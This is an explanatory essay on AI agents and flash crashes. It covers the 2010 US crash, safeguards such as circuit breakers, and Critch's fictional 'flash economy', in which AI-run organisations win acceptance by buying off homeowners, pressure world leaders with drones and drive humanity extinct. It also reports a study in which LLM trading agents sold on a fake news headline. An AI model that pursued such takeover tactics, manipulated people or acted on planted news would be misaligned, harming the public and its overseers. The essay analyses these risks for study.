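# Can AI agents crash an economy faster than people can react? Flash crashes, algorithmic trading and the pace of LLM agents

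## The flash economy story and how to test its claim about speed

A flash crash is a steep fall in market prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known one hit the US stock market on 6 May 2010, when trading programs from many firms reacted to one another's sales and share prices plunged and recovered within the hour. People now often cite it as an example of automated systems going wrong faster than their owners can follow. More people have begun to cite it in the past two years, as companies let large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, trade, buy and pay on their own.

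The programs of 2010 did algorithmic trading, which means they placed orders using fixed rules or a fitted statistical model. An LLM agent is a large language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a search, an order or a payment, and reads the result before choosing the next. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a security study of LLM trading systems, say that agents differ from the older programs because they can adapt and take in ordinary language. A news report can therefore influence their decisions as directly as a price can. This ability also makes them slower than conventional trading programs, because each decision has to wait for the model's reasoning.

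Both sorts of system can take part in a cascade, a chain of actions in which each automated system reacts to the effects of the others' actions. A cascade can happen without any component malfunctioning. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives the example of the 2010 crash, in which several trading algorithms, each working as intended, helped to cause the fall by interacting.

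Some accounts of AI catastrophe extend the pattern from a market to a whole economy. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, named this scenario the "flash economy". *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes many AI-run organisations taking over production within about two years, while people find no way to stop them. Critch wrote the story to illustrate an argument about competition, which depends less on speed than the name suggests.

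### The story and its calendar

On day 1 a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency called GasCoin. To increase transactions and so raise the currency's value, it gives away software that bargains in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which programs make the deals and self-executing contracts collect the money. Each DAO browses the web for profitable business relationships, brokers them by email and keeps a cut. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Each roughly aims to maximise production and exchange in its own industry, but its true objective is a large and opaque set of parameters that training has tuned for productive business practice.

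DAOs that bargain better earn more GasCoin, so most soon acquire computing power and experiment with new methods. By day 90, many can very reliably predict the behaviour of human institutions, including the stock market. Many also start AI research programmes, and one sets up anonymous news sites. Between days 90 and 100, some of these sites begin to leak true information about companies, which makes the companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company, and these benefit both the companies and their customers. Well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers notice how much of the economy now runs through DAOs, but many other people do not.

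In the story, the DAOs then move into the physical economy. Within the first six months, they contract with mining, construction and robotics companies for raw materials, well-defended facilities and machines. From month 6 to month 12, a DAO that has grown rich on the stock market builds free houses. Ten carpenters with robots can finish one in six hours, and 100,000 carpenters build 10,000 a day. By the end of the year, more robots have raised the rate to 100,000 a day. Homeowners who might press for regulation receive free cars and yachts. At the start of year two, a DAO brokers worldwide nuclear disarmament, using lethal drones to pressure some of the leaders. Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out. By the time people agree that this economy is working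 against them, they depend on its facilities and cannot overcome its defences. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

Critch takes no position on how fast the story could run in reality. He cares about the mechanism, which he calls a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it keeps going when somebody interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters which participant performs which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. The person in front may change several times while the destination stays the same. Someone who wants to keep one member away may even find it easier to talk the whole group out of the plan.

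Critch makes his case about economies by changing the details of the story. Three slower versions, all titled "Production Web", come before the flash economy. Software replaces managers first in the original and engineers first in one variant. Automated companies in the original abandon the banks for digital currencies because banks are too slow, but in another variant some banks automate themselves and keep the business. All the versions end in extinction, because the companies that automate most take business from the rest. Critch describes that competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps favouring faster production whichever job disappears first. Aligning or shutting down one AI system leaves the loop intact. He therefore wants AI systems with strong preferences against pushing people aside and an economy with less pressure to produce, and he considers both arguably necessary.

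Critch writes that such processes can arise whatever the speed of the agents that carry them out. Speed matters in his argument because it affects how much time people have to step in. He imagines two wars that begin with a false alarm from a country's attack-detection system. In one, the system retaliates by itself, and in the other, human officers retaliate because the system has misinformed them and their orders require it. Everyone dies in both, so a person in the loop is no safeguard if the person's instructions are as rigid as the machine's. A longer war at least offers more chances for someone to propose peace.

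The story's weak point is its assumption that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. One reader raises this objection despite ranking Critch's post among the most important on its subject. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big enough, and customers can rebel. Each company that is slow to change lengthens the story's timeline. Another reader argues that the biggest problems do come from agents with goals of their own, and that the structural account distracts from them.

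### Three kinds of speed

In this debate, "fast" can mean three things. Speed of action is how quickly one action follows another, such as the milliseconds or minutes between a piece of news and an order to sell. Speed of AI progress is how quickly systems gain new abilities. Speed of growth is how quickly the production of things like houses, machines or food increases.

Researchers who compare AI takeover scenarios classify the flash economy as "fast" because of its pace of AI progress. Their criterion is a jump in capabilities over a very short period, much faster than extrapolating past progress would suggest. As they read the story, a breakthrough lets several systems become superintelligent over several months. That is unprecedentedly quick but slow enough for the abilities to spread between systems, so many organisations share the takeover. The Production Web versions count as slow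 because their automation takes years, although their companies also negotiate and close deals faster than people can. The stories are otherwise similar. In both, the systems succeed at the objective their training gave them, which is production, but that objective leaves out what people need. Slower progress gives regulators and safety researchers more opportunity to correct problems along the way.

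Speed of action matters little in the flash economy story. The DAOs bargain by email with companies run by people, who answer at their own pace. No event in the story's timeline requires a decision within a second. The first half of the story depends on AI progress, which brings new bargaining methods and then new research programmes by day 90. The rest depends on growth, starting with a tenfold rise in house building in at most six months and followed by the factories.

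A flash crash is fast because orders follow one another very quickly. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, trading programs gained no new abilities and factories did not double their output. A takeover that needs 150 days to reach almost every major company also takes about ten thousand times as long as a twenty-minute crash. Evidence that prices can collapse in minutes is therefore not evidence that production can multiply in months. Rapid progress in AI does not by itself shorten the time an agent spends on one order either, and a smarter model may well take longer.

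### What different writers take from the 2010 crash

Critch has drawn the comparison himself. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort society-wide risks from AI by who is accountable for them. In one category, "diffusion of responsibility", nobody in particular is accountable for the result. They open it with the 2010 crash, in which algorithms from various companies interacted and cut the value of US shares by more than a trillion dollars within minutes, and they also illustrate it with a version of the Production Web. They add that people were able to reverse the damage in 2010 but might not always be able to as AI grows more powerful and pervasive.

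Critch and Russell do discuss speed, as a reason people are excluded from trade. Companies that operate quickly prefer to deal with others that do, so slower, human-run partners drop out. But in this retelling, things turn harmful so gradually that people struggle to act together against it. So Critch and Russell use the crash as an example of missing accountability, and their own story moves much more slowly than the crash did.

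In the Bloomberg essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, Lichfield (2025) takes the crash as a model for all networked systems. He imagines a disaster in July 2028 that starts when a minor bug at a large internet provider brings services down. The services' AI agents order replacement servers from other cloud companies, whose agents mistake the flood of requests for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Companies with their own servers switch them on, demand for electricity jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Self-driving cars stop in the road and block ambulances. Millions of retail investors' agents, set up to exploit unusual price movements, make stock prices swing sharply.

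Every agent in this chain does what its owner built it to do, and Lichfield infers that the danger lies in combinations nobody can predict. He wants governments to fund research into such scenarios, AI companies to test how different models interact, and perhaps a universal identity system for agents. In his story, the chaos kills hundreds of people and lasts for days before a temporary shutdown of all markets and a great deal of work by IT staff restore some order. Although Lichfield does not say so, this ending suggests that people can still stop such a cascade after it has done serious harm.

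Financial officials have a narrower worry. Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the bank, thinks autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison and may require new regulation. A month later, Advisor Perspectives (2026) took a calmer view of the same history. Exchanges adopted automatic circuit breakers after the flash crash, which can give people time to step in if AI-driven trading gets out of hand. The piece also recommends limits on borrowing, which would help the financial system survive accidents, and warns that unduly severe rules could hinder growth.

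Breeden's concern depends on how strongly agents respond to the same events, and the case for circuit breakers depends on how soon they take effect. A single calculation can include both factors.

### A test for being outrun

Start with a disturbance of size s₀, say 1,000 shares that a faulty program sells by mistake. Other systems react to the effect, and each unit of action provokes g units in the next round. This number g is the feedback gain. One round lasts as long as a system takes from receiving information to acting on it, which is the decision delay, τ. After k rounds the size of the disturbance is

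s₀·gᵏ

If g is above 1, growth by a factor M takes ln M / ln g rounds, and the time needed is

τ · ln M / ln g

The cascade is too fast for people to stop when this time is shorter than the intervention time T, which is how long they need to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. M should mark the point at which the damage becomes serious or irreversible. The same T may be short enough for one danger and far too long for another, because prices can recover and exchanges can cancel trades, but nobody can reverse the loss of breathable air.

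With a gain of 1.5, tenfold growth takes about 5.7 rounds. The table gives the time for this gain, a weaker one and a stronger one.

| Decision delay τ | g = 1.1 (24 rounds) | g = 1.5 (5.7 rounds) | g = 3 (2.1 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 24 milliseconds | 5.7 milliseconds | 2.1 milliseconds |
| 10 seconds | 4 minutes | 57 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 240 seconds | 97 minutes | 23 minutes | 8.4 minutes |
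| 1 day | 24 days | 5.7 days | 2.1 days |

The third row is the most relevant to LLM agents because Wang and Saxena use its delay of 240 seconds for their simulated traders, after timing an open-source trading system called TradingAgents. At that delay and a gain of 1.5, a supervisor who can stop the trade within fifteen minutes is in time, but one who needs half an hour is too late. At a delay of one millisecond, no person can react in time at any gain in the table. Only an automatic halt, which a machine carries out once a limit is crossed, can help. The choice of M has a modest effect on these times, because growth by a factor of 100 takes only twice as long as growth by a factor of 10.

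In Critch's story, there are five organisations on day 30 and dozens on day 60. That is something like a tenfold rise in a month, which leaves ample time to telephone a regulator. People still lose because T is even longer, whereas they lose to a flash crash because τ is very short. Many people in the story do not notice what is happening, and those who do have little reason to object because they are receiving free houses. Governments move more slowly than they would in a pandemic because the DAOs appear to be doing good. In a crash, the falling price is enough to alert people. A faster brake of the sort exchanges use would therefore do little against the flash economy unless someone had already decided to use it.

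When g is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the rounds add up to s₀/(1−g). A gain of 0.5 doubles the original disturbance, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Faster agents reach that total sooner but do not raise it. The total can still be damaging if the gain is close to 1 or the first disturbance is large.

LLM agents could cause a large first disturbance without any feedback, because agents that share a model, data or instructions can make the same mistake at the same time. Such correlated errors increase s₀ without changing g. Wang and Saxena gave three language models a shareholding and a set of market situations, and found some selling triggered by news and some triggered by falling prices. gpt-5.6-luna sold on most showings of a fake headline but never traded on price changes alone, so copies of it could start a crash but not amplify one. DeepSeek's model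 also sold on the headline, but it sold after large price falls too once its holding had lost money, so copies of it can feed a cascade. For selling triggered by the headline, the growth formula is irrelevant, and the test is only whether one round of selling does the damage before anyone can intervene.

The formula also treats g and τ as independent, but they are linked when the forces that absorb a shock work at a fixed pace. In a share market those forces are value traders, who buy when the price is below what the asset is worth and sell when it is above. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market the asset is worth $100, and value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that. One program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. Value traders should match that flow once the price has fallen by $2.50, and in the simulation it falls by 2.6 per cent. A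 larger program sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second, and the price falls by 9.2 per cent.

Now suppose that 400 LLM agents with 300 shares each all sell within one 240-second decision cycle. They sell the same 120,000 shares as the slower program, but at 500 a second, and the same division gives a price drop of more than $6. (This is a rough average; in the simulation the price also becomes more sensitive to each sale as volatility rises.) Each agent is slow, taking four minutes over a decision, but the harm comes from their throughput, the number of actions the whole population completes in a given time. If other systems sell when prices fall, a deeper fall draws more of them in, and the gain rises.

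In an invented example, each price fall provokes another twice as large in the next round if nobody buys in the meantime, and buyers repair half of any fall every ten minutes. The gain is then 2 × (½)^(τ/10), where τ is the agents' deliberation time in minutes. If agents deliberate for twenty minutes, the gain is 0.5 and the disturbance dies out. At ten minutes the gain is exactly 1. At five minutes it is 1.4, and tenfold growth takes about 33 minutes. At one minute it is nearly 1.9, and tenfold growth takes less than four minutes. Cutting deliberation from five minutes to one therefore makes the cascade nine times as fast. Agents with the same inclination to sell would cause no cascade if they deliberated for longer than ten minutes.

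However fast the agents become, the gain in this example cannot exceed 2, which is how strongly they respond when no buyer has had time to act. If that limit were 0.8, the agents would not set off a cascade at any speed. Buyers can also act sooner if they let software make their decisions. This lowers the gain again, because it depends on the agents' delay relative to the buyers' pace.

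## The 2010 flash crash, minute by minute

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, buying in the US share market failed to keep up with selling for several minutes. The standard reconstruction is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and two other economists who had worked for the CFTC, later examined one market trade by trade.

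The staff describe two failures. Futures prices fell first, until an automatic five-second halt stopped them. Some individual shares then kept falling, a few to one cent, and took about 15 minutes to recover while people decided whether it was safe to trade.

### A nervous market

Trading opened that day amid bad news about the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 2.5 per cent, and a standard measure of expected volatility had risen 22.5 per cent since the opening.

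The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. A futures contract commits two parties to a trade at an agreed price on a later date. With the E-mini, the parties settle the difference in cash, at $50 for each point of the index. One contract was worth about $55,000 that afternoon. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the sale earns money if the index falls.

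E-minis trade through an order book, the exchange's list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. A limit order names a price and can wait in the book until somebody accepts it, while a market order takes the best price available at once. If a sale uses up every buy order at the best price, the next sale goes through at a lower one. The amount waiting in the book, which traders call its depth, therefore determines how far a sale of a given size moves the price. Between early morning and 2:30 p.m., buy orders in the E-mini book fell from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

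Market makers supply many of the waiting orders. These firms offer to buy and sell all day, earn the small gap between the two prices, and try never to hold a large position. When a seller arrives a few seconds or minutes before a buyer, they can buy from the seller and then sell to the buyer. In the E-mini market, they had no duty to keep doing this when conditions got worse.

### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

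At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had made a sale of this size within the previous year, combining manual orders with programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes for the whole sale this time.

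High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of these, competing with the fund company's program for buyers. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all volume, mostly by buying and quickly reselling. The higher volume caused the program to sell faster. The E-mini lost about 3 per cent in four minutes.

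Arbitrageurs spread the fall to the share market. When two versions of the same thing trade at different prices, these traders buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. As the E-mini fell, they bought it and sold either individual shares or SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 companies and trades like a single share. SPY also fell by about 3 per cent.

The program's volume rule created a feedback loop, and a rough calculation suggests how strong it was. Suppose each contract the program sold led to v contracts of trading within a minute, counting the sale itself and any resales. The program would then sell another 0.09v contracts in the next minute, so the loop's gain is 0.09v. Selling would keep growing only if the gain exceeded 1, which requires v to be more than about eleven. Total volume was at least eleven times the program's own sales, but other investors were selling heavily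 too. By 2:45 p.m., the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, while the staff put net sales by all long-term sellers at more than 80,000. If the program caused the same share of all trading, v was about 5 and the gain a little over 0.4. The rule would then have made the selling less than twice as large as it would otherwise have been, which is serious in a thin market but too weak to sustain a cascade.

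The worst of the fall came at 2:45 p.m. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The staff compared this to a game of hot potato, because the same positions passed rapidly from firm to firm. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in those seconds, to its low for the day of 1,056 points. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1 per cent of the morning's depth and enough for roughly a quarter of a second of trading at that rate.

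At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that this automatic halt guards against a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The exchange stops matching orders if the chain would move the price more than 6 index points. This limit applies to a sudden jump through the order book, so a fall made up of many smaller steps can go much further. The E-mini had already lost more than 5 per cent in the previous four and a half minutes.

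For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could take place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. Prices steadied at 2:45:33 p.m. and soon began to climb. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing buy orders. The timing supports this view, though nobody can know what would have happened without the pause.

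The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., so it sold its last 40,000 contracts in under six minutes, at roughly 7,000 a minute, while prices rose. Before the pause, it had averaged 2,700 a minute while prices collapsed. The program did far less harm once buyers had returned, even though it was selling more than twice as fast.

### Individual shares after 2:45 p.m.

Many firms that made markets in shares had set their trading systems to pause if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening before trading again. The fall in the E-mini and SPY triggered many of these pauses at about the same time.

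Firms told the regulators' staff that their traders and risk managers next asked whether the prices were real or the result of faulty data, how much money they had lost, and whether their computers could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, because so many kinds of securities were falling together. Some firms returned with less generous prices or smaller orders, and a significant number left the market entirely. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

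Each firm had sensible reasons to pause, but the pauses harmed the market. The exchange's halt in E-mini trading stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas when a market maker halted its own system, its buy orders disappeared while everybody else's sell orders kept coming. Many of those sell orders came from small investors who had left stop orders with their brokers. Some brokers' trading partners normally bought such shares themselves, but that afternoon they sent the orders to the exchanges, where few buyers were left.

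For some shares, the only quotes left were stub quotes, placeholders posted by market makers who had to show a price at all times, at levels where they never expected to trade. A market order has no price limit, so an order to sell could go through at one cent and an order to buy at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. But more than 98 per cent of the shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of the 2:40 price.

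Buyers returned as firms finished their checks, and most securities were back at sensible prices by about 3:00 p.m. The E-mini was close to its earlier level by 3:08. Pengelly's *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash* reports that the Dow fell 998.5 points, rebounded almost as quickly and closed at 10,520.32. The main indices ended the day about 3 per cent down.

### How fast each link ran

| Link | Time | Who or what acted |
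|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders send and change orders | Milliseconds | Programs |
| The fund company's program responds to volume | One minute | A program with no price limit |
| High-frequency traders sell part of their holding | About three minutes | Programs |
| The exchange pauses the E-mini | Five seconds | An automatic halt |
| Market makers check their risks and return to shares | Up to about 15 minutes | People |
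| Exchanges cancel extreme trades | After the market closed | People |

The growth test shows that the crash as a whole ran much more slowly than its fastest traders, so the speed of their orders is a poor guide to the speed of the crash. The E-mini fell by about 0.75 per cent a minute from 2:41 to 2:45 p.m., then by nearly 7 per cent a minute during the hot-potato seconds. The rate of decline therefore grew ninefold in a little over two minutes, measured between the middles of the two periods. With a feedback gain of 1.5, ninefold growth takes about 5.4 rounds, so each round would have lasted about 26 seconds. With the same gain and a decision delay of one millisecond, the acceleration would have taken about five milliseconds. Two price changes are not enough to separate the gain from the delay, so very short rounds with a gain only just above 1 would also fit the slow acceleration.

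People had some time to act. The fund company's program ran for thirteen minutes before the exchange halted trading, and the steep part of the fall lasted four and a half minutes. A supervisor with a stop button and clear instructions could have stopped the program in that time. Market makers faced a harder decision, because they had to work out whether the prices were genuine before risking money on them.

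The exchange could impose a five-second pause without knowing what had caused the crash, but a full explanation took months. The SEC and CFTC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the crash. In it, staff described a technological imbalance in which trading ran in microseconds but data collection was not fully automated. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010) announced the agencies' joint report on 1 October, almost five months after the crash.

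### The dispute over causes

The staff blamed a large automated sale in a market that was already short of buyers. CME Group objected that the seller was an institution protecting part of a $75 billion portfolio, and that its orders were legitimate and in line with market practice. The 75,000 contracts it sold were 1.3 per cent of that day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program ran. Market sentiment had also turned negative before the program started.

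CME Group had an interest in defending its own market, but its figures are sound. Volume is the wrong measure, though, because it counts a contract again each time it changes hands. It is more useful to compare the program's sales with the number of contracts that buyers were willing to keep. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The program's 35,000 contracts were enough to account for that difference.

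In a second defence, CME Group's executive chairman told the Senate banking committee that for most of the hour from 2:00 to 3:00 p.m., the gap between the best buying and selling prices in the E-mini was a quarter of a point, the smallest the exchange allows (Duffy, 2010). This means somebody was usually ready to trade near the last price, but the gap doesn't measure depth, the number of contracts people were willing to trade near that price, which ran out during the crash.

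Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund company's program could not have pushed prices down because it only placed orders that waited for a buyer. Menkveld and Yueshen examined the program's trades in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* and found that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which take whatever price is available. This evidence contradicts Nanex's objection to the official account.

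Kirilenko and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether high-frequency traders changed their behaviour when prices fell. They had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, showing the accounts on both sides. Using only data from the three days before the crash, they picked out those of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded often but held little. They classed the 16 most active of these as High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200, as Market Makers. They then compared each group's holdings with the price, second by second.

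The High Frequency Traders behaved on 6 May much as they had before. They tended to buy just as the price rose and sell just as it fell, and they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Their share of volume dropped from 34 to 29 per cent as total volume more than doubled. The Market Makers normally bought as the price fell, but this pattern changed during the crash. They never held more than 1,500 contracts. The two groups together never held more than 6,000, and the fund company was trying to sell more than twelve times that many.

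Traders can make a crash worse without changing their strategy. In the 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants. A trader who sells 2,000 contracts to return to a normal holding does little harm on a calm day, but on 6 May those sales coincided with significant further price falls.

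The limit on holdings is the most important finding for the question of speed. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theory by Huang and Wang in which a market crashes without any bad news because a burst of selling exceeds what market makers can hold. The price must then fall far enough to attract other buyers. This theory requires a high rate of selling, but not fast traders.

The official report is not fully independent of the trading study, because the regulators' staff based part of their account of the E-mini on an early version of the study. The economists had records only of completed trades, timed to the nearest second, so they could not see orders that a trader placed and then cancelled. Cancelled orders were central to the criminal case that followed.

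Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' home near London's Heathrow Airport. Police arrested him in April 2015. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, on charges that he had contributed to the crash, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing* reports that he agreed to forfeit $12.9 million. Spoofing means placing orders to influence the price rather than to trade. A large sell order suggests that many people want to sell, so other traders lower their prices. The spoofer then withdraws the order before anyone accepts it.

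Sarao originally faced 22 counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. In January 2020, after prosecutors praised his help in identifying other market cheats, a judge in Chicago gave him a year of home detention on top of the four months he had already spent in jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the sell-off. His guilty plea is good evidence that he manipulated the market, but it also meant that no trial tested how much of the fall he caused. The staff's account of the sale and the missing buyers does not depend on him.

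Other researchers have studied how the market was organised. Investors could buy exposure to the same companies through the E-mini, SPY or individual shares, and shares traded on many exchanges at once. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. If so, buyers in one market were no longer available to sellers in the other. Madhavan (2012) found that the funds whose prices fell to stub quotes were those whose trading was relatively dispersed across exchanges. This helps explain why some funds collapsed while others tracking similar shares did not, but it is less useful for explaining why the E-mini fell first.

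Easley, Lopez and O'Hara (2011) found a warning sign that appeared before the fund company started selling. Their measure of how likely market makers were to be trading against better-informed traders had been abnormally high for hours, which gave market makers a reason to pull back. That fits the shrinking order book that the staff saw before 2:30 p.m.

Most of this evidence is compatible. Market makers had already withdrawn many of their offers, the fund company sold far more than those still buying could hold, and the fall spread through firms that traded in several markets. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart*, a response to the official report, that there was "no one culprit". The fund company's choice of program still deserves more blame than the other causes, because a price limit or a longer schedule would have removed much of the pressure at little cost.

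### Why the damage was reversible

The companies in the S&P 500 had the same factories, staff and customers at 3:00 p.m. as at 2:30, so their shares were a bargain at the bottom of the crash. Investors had a reason to buy as soon as they trusted the prices. The largest seller also had a fixed amount to sell and stopped when it had sold it.

The futures market was easy to halt because every E-mini trade went through one exchange. The exchange could stop all E-mini trading at once for five seconds, with little loss to traders who had done nothing wrong. The share market had no equivalent pause across all its exchanges that afternoon, although regulators later introduced one for individual shares.

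People can also undo trades, because each one is recorded with a known buyer and seller. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel every trade made at a price 60 per cent or more away from the security's 2:40 price. Critch and Russell are therefore right that people reversed damage in 2010, but the cancellations covered only the most extreme trades. Buyers returning to the market had already reversed most of the fall.

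The power to cancel trades also made the crash worse. If a firm bought a share and immediately resold it at a profit, an exchange could cancel one of the two trades and leave the firm stuck with the other. Several firms gave this risk as a reason for staying out of the market. CME Group later asked for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling trades or adjusting their prices. The 60 per cent cutoff also left some investors with large losses. An investor whose stop order had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold at $20 did not.

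## Algorithmic trading since 2010: machine speed and automatic halts

Five weeks after the crash of May 2010, US exchanges began to pause trading automatically in individual stocks whose prices moved too far. They later replaced that system with a more refined one, and regulators required brokers to check orders before sending them. These rules are based on the idea that when programs act too fast for people to react, other programs should stop them.

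Programs did about two-thirds of trading in 2022, up from 30 per cent a decade earlier, according to figures from Nasdaq Nordic, which runs the Stockholm exchange, reported in Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* (2022). Danielsson's lecture slides on financial stability, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), give rough times for each stage of a crisis. Trading agents react to new data within milliseconds or seconds. Firms withdraw their offers and cut their risks over minutes to hours, demands for extra collateral take hours to days, and the authorities respond over days to weeks.

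No supervisor can react within a few milliseconds, so a program that trades in a microsecond is barely harder for a person to stop than one that takes a millisecond. Firms pay for the extra speed to beat one another. Everyone else needs safeguards that act quickly and on the right thing.

### How the safeguards work

| Safeguard | What sets it off | When it acts | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
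| Broker's pre-trade check | An order that is too large, badly priced or duplicated, or a firm that has passed its capital limit | Before the order reaches an exchange | Staff correct the order or raise the limit |
| Kill switch, which cuts a program off from the market | A loss limit or a person's command | As soon as somebody or something triggers it | Staff reconnect the program |
| Price band on a single share | Quotes at the edge of the band | At once, with a five-minute pause if prices stay there for 15 seconds | An auction |
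| Market-wide halt | A fall of 7, 13 or 20 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous close | At once, for 15 minutes at the first two levels and for the rest of the day at the third | On a fixed timetable |
| Cancelled trades | A price that is clearly a mistake | After the trade, sometimes hours later | Trading need not stop |

An automatic pause in trading a US share runs for a set time and ends in an auction. People get a few minutes to think and place orders, but nobody has to certify that the danger is over. The arrangement is often described as machines stopping trading and people deciding when to resume, which is only partly accurate for US shares. That division of labour makes sense because a program can detect that a price has crossed a set limit without knowing why, but somebody has to judge whether the new price is reasonable before buying.

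Brokers are the first to check orders. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to block mistaken orders and stop trading that would exceed limits the broker has set in advance. The rule covers orders from customers and from the broker's own programs. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls meet the rule.

The price bands are part of a plan called Limit Up-Limit Down, which exchanges phased in between April 2013 and May 2014. Moise and Flaherty (2017), two SEC economists, explain how the bands work in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. Each share's reference price is its average trade price over the previous five minutes, updated only when a new average differs from the current reference price by at least 1 per cent. Trades may take place only within a set percentage of the reference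 price, and that percentage depends on the share's tier. Tier 1 covers shares in the main large-company indices and some heavily traded funds, and Tier 2 covers everything else.

If the reference price is $100 and the band is 5 per cent, nobody can trade below $95, which rules out the one-cent trades of May 2010. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $95 and the highest bid is below that, the share enters a limit state. The limit state ends if buyers take all the offers at $95, or sellers withdraw them, within 15 seconds. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute trading pause on every market that trades it.

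Moise and Flaherty found that most limit states came from a temporary shortage of orders and ended within the 15 seconds, although they warn that exchanges define these shortages differently. A person cannot investigate anything in 15 seconds, so programs probably resolve most of the shortages, and the five-minute pause is for those they don't resolve.

Because the reference price follows the market, the bands restrain sudden moves better than steady ones. If a share falls by 1 per cent of its starting price every minute, its five-minute average lags by about two and a half minutes, which puts it about 2.5 points above the current price. The 1 per cent rule can add roughly another point, but the total gap is still less than 5 per cent, so the share could lose a fifth of its value in twenty minutes without reaching the band. At 2 per cent a minute, it would reach the band quickly.

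The market-wide halt covers slow falls as well, because it measures them from the previous day's close. US exchanges first adopted such halts in October 1988 in response to the 1987 crash, according to the legal analysis *2020 Hindsight* (2020). Only a fall in the index triggers the halt, so it does not protect a single share that falls on its own.

### Errors inside one firm

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading volume in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. The SEC's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the mistake step by step.

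Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July a technician copied new SMARS code to seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that made it stop once an order was complete, and they didn't retest it. The new code reused the setting that used to switch Power Peg on. When 212 customer orders with this setting reached the eighth server, it began sending small orders without stopping.

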